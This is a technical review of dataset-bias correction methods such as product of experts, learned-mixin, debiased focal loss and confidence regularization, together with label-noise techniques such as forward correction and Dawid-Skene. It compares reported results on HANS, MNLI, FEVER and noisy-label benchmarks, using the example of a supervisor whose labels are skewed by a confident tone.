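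But a gate that can switch off the bias-only model where it is unreliable can also switch it off everywhere. The credulous rater shows why the loss doesn't prevent this. In the calibration example, the main model supplied the rater's log-odds minus the tone-only model's 2.09. With a gate, it supplies his log-odds minus the gate times 2.09:

| Gate | Main model's log-odds, confident false answers | Probability | Main model's log-odds, confident true answers | Probability |
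|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 3.89 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −2.79 | 0.06 | −0.29 | 0.43 |

All three rows have exactly the same training loss on the rater's labels, provided the main model can recognise tone. With a gate of 0, the main model has learned the rater's error in full, while with a gate of 2 it rejects true answers because they sound confident. The verdicts are right for gates between about 0.66 and 1.86, but the loss doesn't favour that range. The gate reached in training depends on incidental things, such as whether the main model learns the cue before the gate has grown.

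Xiong and colleagues make the same point formally. Their result about the optimal main model covers the other methods they study but not learned-mixin, because learned-mixin's gate is trainable. In their experiments on HANS, better calibration of the word-overlap model improved the plain product but slightly lowered learned-mixin's accuracy, though scores varied by about 3 points between runs.

The gate did collapse in practice. Clark and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model with a bias-only model that picked sentences sharing many words with the question. The gate averaged 0.13. On passages with added misleading sentences, the main model scored 42.3, about the same as the 42.5 from ordinary training. In a second question-answering task, the gate averaged 0.25.

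Their remedy is a penalty on the entropy of the bias-only model's contribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the formula is

penalty = w · H(B^g, rescaled), where H(z) = −Σ z(k) · log z(k)

The constant w sets the penalty's strength. With a gate of 0, the entropy for the "nobody" pair is 1.10, the highest possible value for three labels. It falls to 0.61 with a gate of 1 and 0.17 with a gate of 2. The penalty therefore discourages ignoring the bias-only model. With the penalty, the average gates in the two question-answering tasks rose from 0.13 to 5.16 and from 0.25 to 5.01, and the score on misleading passages rose to 51.8.

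However, the penalty keeps falling as the gate grows past 1, so the designer has to choose w carefully, and the training data is little help in doing so. Clark and colleagues chose it by checking results on the test sets, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. Their values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0. To choose w, a designer with only a mistaken supervisor's labels would need some trusted labels on examples where the cue fails. The plain product avoids this requirement because its gate is fixed.

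### Changing the weight of each example

The bias-only model can also be useful without any combined prediction. He and colleagues tried simply deleting the training examples that the biased classifier got right, but this discarded a lot of data and reduced accuracy on ordinary test sets considerably. Instance reweighting, which Clark and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps every example and reduces the influence of the easy ones:

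loss = −(1 − B(y)) · log M(y)

Liu and colleagues also divide by the total weight in each batch, so that only the relative weights matter.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, add a control over how strongly the weights differ. They call the result debiased focal loss:

loss = −(1 − B(y))^γ · log M(y)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with γ = 1 it is instance reweighting. The default was γ = 2. A third option weights each example by 1 / B(y). For each of these methods, the table shows the size of the gradient on the observed label's logit for the "nobody" pair.

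| Method | Label is contradiction | Label is entailment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Product of experts | 0.16 | 0.96 | 6.1 |
| Reweighting by 1 − B(y) | 0.12 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 26 |
| Weighting by 1 / B(y) | 0.75 | 14.00 | 19 |

Xiong and colleagues show that weighting by 1 / B(y) leads to the same optimum as the product. However, weighting can make a single example count twenty times as much as usual, which makes training sensitive to a few odd examples or wrong labels. With the product, the gradient never exceeds 1 for any logit.

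With only two labels, reweighting by 1 − B(y) has the same optimum as the product, because 1 minus the probability of one label is the probability of the other. For the credulous rater, both give confident false answers a probability of 0.33. Two labels also mean that γ multiplies the bias-only model's log-odds, so debiased focal loss with γ = 2 has the same effect as a gate of 2 and would make the main model reject confident true answers. That default worked well for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues on language inference, but it could be too strong for a rater's "correct" and "incorrect" labels.

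With three labels, reweighting by 1 − B(y) can fail badly. Clark and colleagues tested a token that matched the label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one label and left the other two equally likely. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly all the same. The product uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels, while a weight uses only the correct label's. Test accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product.

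Both approaches treat a correct prediction from the bias-only model as a sign that an example is biased, but it isn't always one. *Guide the Learner* (2023) objects that the main model may solve the same example without relying on the bias, in which case reducing the example's influence wastes useful data.

The name "product of experts" is also now used loosely. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses it for a weighting scheme that never multiplies two predictions. The scheme gives an example less weight the more confident the bias-only model is in its top label, even if that label is wrong. The "nobody" pair would get the same low weight whether it was labelled entailment or contradiction, although the cue fails only in the entailment version.

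### Training both models together

Most of these methods need two stages, one for each model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined the stages by attaching the bias-only model to the main model as an extra branch and training both at once. The branch can share parts of the main model, such as the sentence encoder. They prevent the branch's loss from changing those shared parts, because otherwise the main model would learn to represent the bias. The branch is trained on its own loss, while the main model is trained with the product of experts or the debiased focal loss. They remove the branch after training. Combining the stages is mostly a convenience, since the objective is otherwise the same.

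They also extended the methods to several known cues. For product of experts, they multiply the main model's probabilities by those of every bias-only model. For debiased focal loss, they first average the bias-only models' predictions. They avoid giving all the cues to one bias-only model because that model could learn relations between them.

Multiplying several bias-only models assumes that their cues are independent given the label. If two of them rely on the same cue, the product counts it twice and the main model over-corrects. Two tone-only models for the credulous rater, each giving confident answers a probability of 0.89, would have the same effect as one such model with a gate of 2. Double counting could easily happen with a real supervisor, because cues such as length, confident wording and neat formatting often occur together.

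A fixed exponent on the bias-only model is a partial fix. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added one when they tested their models on other inference datasets, which contain different amounts of the original bias. They chose the exponent for each dataset using labelled examples from that dataset.

### Confidence regularization

All the methods so far reduce what the main model learns from examples that fit the cue. Clark and colleagues note that this amounts to having less training data. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where those examples are common. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed confidence regularization to avoid this drop in accuracy. The main model still learns the answer to every example, but with less confidence where the cue is enough to predict the answer.

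They first train a teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model, on the original labels in the ordinary way. The teacher then gives a probability T(k) to each label of each training example. Let β be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the label in the data. The method flattens the teacher's probabilities by an amount that depends on β:

S(k) = T(k)^(1 − β) / Σ T(j)^(1 − β)

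The main model trains to match S instead of the original label. S is nearly the same as T when β is close to 0 and nearly uniform when β is close to 1.

Suppose the "nobody" pair has the label contradiction, and the teacher gives contradiction 0.90, neutral 0.08 and entailment 0.02. Here β is 0.80, and the flattened probabilities are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. Contradiction is still the most likely label, so the main model learns the right answer but with less confidence. If the label is instead entailment and the teacher gives entailment 0.90, β is only 0.05 and the target for entailment drops only to 0.89.

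The method has no constants to tune, an advantage over learned-mixin with its penalty. But it needs a trained teacher, which makes it hard to train everything together, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes.

Confidence regularization has a more serious problem when the supervisor is mistaken. Raising probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 makes them more equal but never changes their order, so the main model still learns to favor the teacher's top label. A teacher trained on the credulous rater's labels gives confident false answers a 0.80 probability of being correct. After flattening, the average target for these answers is about 0.59, and the main model still classifies them as correct. Confidence regularization suits a dataset whose labels are right, where the aim is to stop a model from relying too much on a shortcut. Correcting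 a wrong label requires a method that can reverse the order of the probabilities, as dividing by the bias-only model's probabilities can.

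## What debiasing achieved in language inference, and its costs

Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. Researchers fine-tuned it on MNLI twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a bias-only model, and compared the two versions on MNLI's evaluation data and on HANS. The MNLI evaluation data contain the same artifacts as the training data, so a drop in accuracy there is a drawback of debiasing. HANS includes many pairs on which word overlap misleads, and debiasing is meant to raise accuracy on it. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on HANS.

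The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training before the arrow and debiased training after it. In the "known" rows, the designers built the bias-only model from word-overlap features. In the "unknown" rows, they used a weak model that received the whole input.

| Experiment | Bias | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, product of experts | known | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
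| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | known | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts | known | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss | known | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | known | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, product of experts | unknown | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
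| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | unknown | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts | unknown | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product plus ordinary loss | unknown | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |

Every method in the table raised HANS accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The gain was about the same whether or not researchers named the cue, but the plain product lowered MNLI accuracy by 3 to 4 points when they didn't, compared with about 1 point or less when the cue was known. Utama and colleagues suggest that a weak model picks up several biases at once, so it reduces the training signal from more examples. The best HANS scores were still below the crowd workers' average of 76%.

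### Gains and losses within HANS

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments and half are not, so the overall score can hide opposite changes in the two halves. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, ordinary BERT got 98% of the entailment pairs right and 27% of the others. Trained with the product of experts, it got 81% and 56%. The 6-point overall gain combines a gain of about 30 points on the non-entailment pairs with a 17-point loss on the entailment pairs.

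Sanh and colleagues also report scores on the two halves for earlier work. Clark and colleagues' product scored 65% on entailment and 71% on non-entailment, so it no longer favored entailment at all. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product scored 96% and 33%, much closer to ordinary BERT. (Those two figures average slightly less than the overall score in the table.) The two models behaved very differently even though both groups combined BERT with overlap features by the same rule and got similar overall scores. A model that rejects real entailments because the words overlap has begun to over-correct, like the main model that rejected true answers because they sounded confident.

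He et al. reported an F1 score for each class instead of accuracy, so their results don't fit the table. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and recall, the share of that class's examples that it finds. A model that labels every HANS pair as entailment gets an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. Ordinary BERT scored almost the same on the subsequence pairs, at 66.7 and 0.4. Residual fitting with the handcrafted overlap model raised these scores to 71.2 and 41.2. On the lexical-overlap pairs, it raised the non-entailment score from 7.8 to 70.9. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

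Their hypothesis-only model, which cannot detect overlap, raised that last F1 score further, to 79.8. But when Karimi Mahabadi et al. debiased BERT against cues in the hypothesis, its HANS accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. He et al. trained their debiased BERT for twice as many passes as the ordinary one, so part of their gain may come from longer training, and some of the rest from chance differences between runs.

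The improvement also carried over poorly to other tests of the same cues. He and colleagues tried two stress tests that add a meaningless phrase, such as "false is not true" or "true is true", to introduce a negation or reduce the overlap. Ordinary BERT's entailment F1 was only 2.4 on the negation test and 19.2 on the overlap test. With the overlap model, the scores were 4.3 and 15.0.

### Other cues and other tasks

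To test whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis, researchers use the "hard" part of a test set, which contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On SNLI's hard set, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2%, and their debiased focal loss raised it to 83.0%. Both methods lowered accuracy on the full SNLI test set by less than a point. On the hard part of MNLI, the product of experts raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2%.

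Training with a bias-only model for one cue did little to reduce reliance on the other. Debiasing against overlap left the hard MNLI score almost unchanged, at 77.9%, and debiasing against hypothesis cues didn't help on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias-only model for each cue and got most of the gain on both tests, scoring 78.6% on hard MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. Designers who know about only one of two cues should therefore expect to correct only that one.

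Debiasing also improved BERT a lot on fact verification. In the FEVER dataset, a model reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Claims containing phrases such as "did not" are often labeled "refutes". A second test set, FEVER-Symmetric, pairs each claim with evidence for different labels, so the claim alone doesn't predict the label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT in a product of experts with a claim-only model, which raised accuracy on this set from 56.5% to 66.3% with no loss on the ordinary data.

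Other groups found smaller gains. Utama and colleagues used product-of-experts training with their own claim-only model. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.7%, but accuracy on ordinary data fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. Sanh and colleagues, who didn't specify the bias, raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% but lost 3.6 points on ordinary data.

Clark and colleagues also tested visual question answering on VQA-CP v2, a dataset made by re-splitting an existing one so that the common answers differ between training and testing. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The bias-only model's only input was the question's type, one of 65.

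The model scored 39.2% with ordinary training and 39.9% with the plain product. Learned-mixin, which adjusts the bias-only model's influence for each question, reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the entropy penalty. The best earlier method had scored 42.3%. The gain is large, but the test may overstate it. The common answers change between training and test, so a model can score better by avoiding answers that were common in training, even if it makes no better use of the image. Clark and colleagues gave no score for questions with unchanged answer frequencies, which would have shown how much accuracy these methods lose there.

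Inference datasets from other sources are a more neutral check because nobody designed them to penalize a particular shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four such datasets without further tuning. Debiasing against overlap improved accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. When the bias was not identified in advance, debiasing improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

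Sanh and colleagues had mixed results with models trained on SNLI. Their product of experts gained more than 4 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lost 6 points on a diagnostic set that covers many kinds of inference. It also lost 3 points on SNLI's hard set, where methods that target a named cue had gained.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary data

Some loss on ordinary data is expected, because the cue does help there. Utama and colleagues found that a product-of-experts model lost accuracy largely on examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy on MNLI returned to normal, but the poor score on HANS also returned.

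Debiasing reduces accuracy much more for weaker main models. He and colleagues also debiased a decomposable attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences without using their order. With the handcrafted overlap model, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, a loss of 13 points compared with BERT's 3. On SNLI, with a bias-only model that used all the words without their order, it fell from 85.3% to 62.6%, while BERT lost 6 points. The decomposable attention model could learn little that the bias-only model hadn't already learned. This is mildly encouraging for weak-to-strong training, because its main model is the more capable one.

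The easiest way to recover ordinary accuracy is to weaken the correction. Sanh and colleagues did this by adding back some of the ordinary training loss. This recovered about 2 of the 3 accuracy points lost on MNLI, but accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs fell from 56% to 41%.

Utama and colleagues instead reduced the bias-only model's influence gradually during training. With product-of-experts training, this recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. In a further test on paraphrases, they reduced the influence to zero, and the model became about as biased as under ordinary training. The shortcut was still easy to learn late in training, even after many steps of learning without it.

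### Confidence regularization's results

Confidence regularization does better on this trade-off. In Utama and colleagues' comparison, it raised HANS accuracy by 8 points and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. The product of experts reached almost the same HANS score, 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Learned-mixin kept most of its MNLI accuracy but reached only 64.9% on HANS.

The bias-only model accounts for 4.7 points of the 8-point gain. The other 3.3 points came from training the main model on a teacher's probabilities, which raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4% even without any correction for bias.

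Confidence regularization also improved calibration on MNLI, reducing expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 9.0 to 5.4. However, it was less effective than the product of experts against hypothesis cues. It raised accuracy on the hard MNLI set from 76.8% to 78.3%, while the product of experts reached 79.8%.

Debiasing worked much less well on paraphrases. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. They tested it on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Ordinary BERT got 96.9% of the PAWS duplicates right but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-duplicates to just 19.8%. The product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but accuracy on PAWS duplicates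 fell to 71.0%, and accuracy on QQP's own duplicates fell from 88.4% to 80.8%.

The difference lies in how much of the training data the cue explains. The overlap model predicted the right label with a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the QQP examples, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. Confidence regularization made the targets nearly uniform for these many QQP pairs, so the model learned very little from them. With 2,500 PAWS examples added to the training data, overall accuracy on PAWS reached 77.1% with confidence regularization and 71.6% with ordinary training. The method therefore needs a fair number of examples on which the cue fails, and so do the other methods. Product of experts also failed when Sanh and colleagues planted an almost perfectly reliable cue in MNLI.

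### Variation between runs

Training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights of the classification layer, can get very different HANS scores. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, by Mendelson and Belinkov, reports that ordinary BERT got 38.9% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five seeds. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, reports 9.5% for the same model on the same pairs. On MNLI, changing the seed usually changes the result by only a few tenths of a point.

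The overall HANS score is steadier but still noisy. Three groups trained BERT in a product of experts with overlap features and got 66.3%, 67.9% and 69.2%. That spread of nearly 3 points, for essentially one method, is larger than many of the differences between methods in the table. Since every group improved on ordinary training, the results support a gain, but not a ranking of the methods. Clark and colleagues, whose simple reweighting beat their product of experts on HANS, also saw large differences between runs and suspected that combining two models made training less stable.

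One of the shallow models that Utama and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples never did better than random guessing. This failure is easy to spot from the model's accuracy on ordinary data. A main model that has kept the overlap heuristic is harder to detect because its MNLI accuracy looks normal.

### Settings chosen on the challenge set

HANS has no development set for choosing settings. Clark and colleagues had tuned learned-mixin's penalty on the test sets, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did the same with debiased focal loss to make the comparison fair. They tried five values of γ and picked the best. HANS accuracy rose from 69.3% with the default setting to 72.0%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Tuning on the test set raised HANS accuracy by almost 3 points, about as much as the difference between many published methods.

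The design of the bias-only model can also draw on knowledge of the test. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave theirs three features that match the three heuristics in HANS. Clark and colleagues did something similar for a reading-comprehension test whose makers had added misleading sentences to each passage. These sentences never repeated a number or pronoun from the question, so they made their bias-only model ignore numbers and pronouns. With learned-mixin and the penalty, this change raised the score from 48.3 to 51.8.

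These results show what the methods can do when the designer knows how the error arises and roughly what the test looks like. Utama and colleagues chose the settings for their unknown-bias experiments using only training data, so their gains on HANS are better evidence of how the methods would handle a cue that nobody has identified.

### Whether the bias is gone or only unused

A better HANS score means that a model relies less on overlap when it predicts, but doesn't show whether the model has stopped representing overlap internally. To find out, Mendelson and Belinkov removed the classification layer from ordinary and debiased BERT models and kept the vector that each model computes for a sentence pair. They trained a linear probe to tell from this vector whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Half of the pairs had this property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

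The probe was right 88.8% of the time on ordinary BERT and 91.7% on BERT trained with a product of experts. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may reach a high score only after a lot of training. Online coding was therefore also used to measure how quickly the probe learned.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit yes-or-no answers about a property to a receiver who already has the vectors. Sending each answer directly takes one bit. In online coding, the sender and receiver train identical probes on the answers already sent, then use the probes' predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. The easier it is to read the property from the vectors, the fewer bits it takes to send all the answers. The compression score is the uncoded length divided by the coded length, so a score of 1 means the probe didn't help.

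| Model | Compression for overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, known bias | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract from the model, and debiasing made it easier still. A compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per answer, and 4.9 means about 0.20. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trend for subsequences. In general, the bias was easier to extract from models that relied less on it.

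One possible explanation is that the main model needs to detect overlap to correct for it. The bias-only model favours entailment whenever the words overlap, so the main model has to recognise the pairs where this is wrong and favour non-entailment for them. Recognising overlap is also harmless in itself, and comparing two sentences properly probably requires it.

The result still limits what developers can expect from debiasing. If they later fine-tune the model on data with the same bias, a new classification layer could easily use the cue. The probing experiments didn't test whether such a model relearns the shortcut faster, but nothing in them suggests that debiasing would prevent it.

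### Results since 2025

The BERT experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but a few recent papers have returned to the method. *UNMASK* describes a system that looks for shortcuts in a dataset and keeps those that pass statistical checks. Using these shortcuts in a product of experts with BERT-base raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 83.7%. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%.

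A simpler method, which only used single words associated with a label, reached 40.1% on those pairs. Single words can't express overlap between two sentences, so a large part of the gain didn't come from capturing the cue that HANS tests. That fits He and colleagues' surprising result with a hypothesis-only model. The full system's lead over the simpler method is uncertain, because the full system's score had a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three seeds and the simpler method was run with only one seed.

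In April 2026, Mathew reported results for a weighting method on SNLI, using ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters. Accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The small loss of accuracy matches what earlier work found for SNLI. The drop in agreement is harder to interpret, because even a perfect classifier agrees with a hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right.

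The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. If all the numbers come from the same test set, only the lower figure is possible, because two models that are right 89.1% and 57.7% of the time must both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported agreement. At 45.8%, the hypothesis-only model was much weaker than earlier ones, which scored over 60% on SNLI, so it probably missed many of the cues. Mathew also found an improvement from 78.9% to 82.7% on examples with both negation and word overlap, but with 150 examples this is about six more correct answers.

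Much larger models may still be sensitive to word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on inference with metaphorical sentences and their literal paraphrases. The models tended to do worse when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words, and the paper suggests that high overlap may explain their strong results on the metaphorical pairs. The link with overlap is a correlation, and longer sentences also went with lower scores. The result doesn't show that the models accept false entailments when the words match, which is what HANS measures. Qwen2.5 is now several generations old, so it is also weak evidence of how the best current models would do on HANS.

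## Shortcuts with correct labels and supervisors with wrong labels

In the language inference datasets, the labels are mostly right. Crowd workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to match it, and their writing habits produced the cue. A model that fits every training label makes no mistakes on the training data. Its errors appear on other data, where the cue no longer predicts the label.

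When a rater is credulous, the cue causes some of his labels to be wrong, so a student that fits every label learns his mistakes. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. The wrong labels are a further difficulty, because Clark and colleagues derived the product of experts for cases where the cue and the other evidence both point to a correct label.

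Research on noisy labels assumes that some labels are wrong. Many of its methods also train an extra component alongside the student and discard it afterwards. That component models how the labeller turns the true label into the given one, while a bias-only model predicts the given label from the cue without using the true one.

### The error channel and forward correction

Write the error channel as T(j | i), the probability that the labeller gives label j when the true class is i. The careless rater from the first section, for example, says "correct" for 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones. If p(i) is the probability that an input belongs to class i, the probability that the labeller gives it label j is

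P(label j) = Σ T(j | i) · p(i)

where the sum runs over the true classes.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, build this formula into the loss. The student predicts the true class, the channel converts its prediction into a prediction of the labeller's label, and the cross-entropy loss applies to the converted prediction:

loss = −log Σ T(label | i) · p(i)

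They call this forward correction. After training, the student's own output p is the prediction, and the channel is no longer needed.

The method works because average cross-entropy is lowest when the converted prediction matches how often the labeller gives each label. Those frequencies are the true class probabilities converted by T. If T is invertible, only one set of class probabilities produces them, so the student minimizes the loss only by predicting the true probabilities. With two classes, T is invertible unless the labeller says "correct" equally often for true and false answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, an exact T and a student flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

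Patrini and colleagues also derive a backward correction, which uses the inverse of T to combine the losses for the different labels. When the careless rater says "correct", the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for "correct" minus 0.33 times the loss for "incorrect". Averaged over her errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on true labels for any student, which is a stronger guarantee than the forward correction has. But the corrected loss can be negative. For example, it is −0.63 if the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.9. The forward correction also usually did better in experiments.

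In those experiments, the researchers deliberately changed labels, mostly to a similar class, such as a 3 to an 8 or a cat to a dog. In the first three rows below, they changed 60% of the labels in each affected class. For the film reviews, they changed 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. The figures are percentage accuracies on correctly labelled test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, no added errors | Ordinary training | Forward correction, exact T | Forward correction, estimated T |
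|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, photos in 10 classes | 87.8 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, photos in 100 classes | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 86.7 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |

With the exact channel, the student recovered most of the lost accuracy even where most labels in a class were wrong. The estimated channel was much less reliable. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they looked for an input that the network assigned to that class with very high confidence, and assumed that it truly belonged there. They then used the network's probabilities for that input as estimates of the labeller's error rates for the class. This method needs no trusted labels, but it needs some unmistakable examples of every class and a network that accurately predicts the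 labeller's behaviour.

They also tested real errors, using a million clothing photos with noisy labels and 50,000 with checked labels, from which they estimated T. Forward correction reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 75.2% for a network trained only on the 50,000 checked labels. Fine-tuning the corrected network on the checked labels raised it to 80.4%, but they didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed. The large gains came from errors that the researchers had generated with a channel of exactly the assumed form.

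Even with an exact T, a network can still memorise individual wrong labels when data is limited. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, tested forward correction with the exact channel on CIFAR-10 with 80% random label noise. Accuracy was 68.4% after the full 200 passes over the data and 72.0% with early stopping. Their method reached 75.4% without early stopping. It also pushes the student towards another class when the student's prediction and the channel together make that class clearly more likely than the observed label.

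### Learning the channel during training

Forward correction fixes T before the student's final training. In *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer*, Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017) instead learn T together with the student. They pass the student's output through a second softmax layer, whose weights represent the channel, and train both the student and this layer on the labeller's labels. *Training Convolutional Networks* (2014) had introduced a similar layer, which also inspired forward correction. Song and colleagues note that the layer must be removed before the network makes predictions on new data.

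The loss does not guarantee that the layer learns the errors. The student can fit the wrong labels itself while the layer learns to pass the student's predictions through unchanged. Much therefore depends on how training starts. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), Goldberger and Ben-Reuven first train the network without the layer and then set the layer's starting weights from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each class gets each label. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) starts with a layer that changes nothing and penalises large weights in it. With suitable settings, the layer absorbed most of the label noise. In that paper, the layer is explicitly meant to overfit the errors, much as a bias-only model is meant to learn the bias.

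A few trusted labels can make a large difference. In *Training a Neural Network in a Low-Resource Setting*, Hedderich and Klakow (2018) tested the layer on a task where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They labelled the text automatically by looking words up in lists, which found only 27% of the names. Trained on these labels alone, Goldberger and Ben-Reuven's model reached an F1 score of 38.8. An ordinary network did better with only 1,018 trusted words. Hedderich and Klakow then used trusted words to set the layer's starting weights and alternated between trusted and automatic labels during training. With as few as 407 trusted words, this model also beat 38.8. A version trained on the same data without those starting weights did much worse.

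### Several labellers

If several people label the same items, their disagreements contain information about who makes which mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patients' true responses. Each labeller has a separate channel, and the estimation alternates between the channels and the truth:

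1. Guess the class of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each labeller gives each label to the items in each guessed class. This gives a first estimate of that labeller's channel.
3. Use the channels to recompute the probability of each class for every item, so that a reliable labeller's label counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results settle.

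The model is still in use. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026), for instance, fits it to turn disagreeing votes into training targets.

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, combine the idea with the noise layer. One network predicts the true class, and a crowd layer uses a separate matrix for each labeller to convert that prediction into the labeller's likely answer. They remove the crowd layer after training.

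In a simulation, five labellers sorted photos of cats and dogs. One labelled 90% of the dogs correctly but also labelled 80% of the cats as dogs, so a "dog" answer from this labeller multiplies the odds that the photo shows a dog by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. The best labeller was right 90% of the time on both animals, so the same answer from that labeller multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, but a majority vote counts the two answers equally.

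Networks trained on majority votes reached 71.4% accuracy, those trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method 76.8%, those with the crowd layer 80.3% and those trained on true labels 84.9%. An older approach, which also learns the network and the channels together but alternates between them, reached 80.2%. The advantage over Dawid and Skene's method therefore seems to come from this joint learning rather than from the layer itself. The order was the same on real photos of places, which crowd workers had labelled with an average accuracy of 69.2%. Majority voting reached 76.7% on these photos, the crowd layer 83.2% and true labels 90.0%.

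These methods assume that labellers err independently given the true class. This is a serious weakness here, because five labellers who all trust a confident tone will accept many of the same false answers. The methods will treat their agreement as evidence that the answers are true and rate all five as reliable, and adding more labellers of the same kind doesn't help.

### Errors that depend on the input

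The channels so far depend on the true class and, with several labellers, on who gives the label. A credulous supervisor needs a different channel for each tone. Suppose a supervisor says "correct" at these rates:

| | True answers | False answers | Likelihood ratio of a "correct" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Plain answers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |

The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. A "correct" label multiplies the odds that an answer is true by 8 if the answer is plain but by only 1.5 if it is confident, so the label is much weaker evidence for confident answers.

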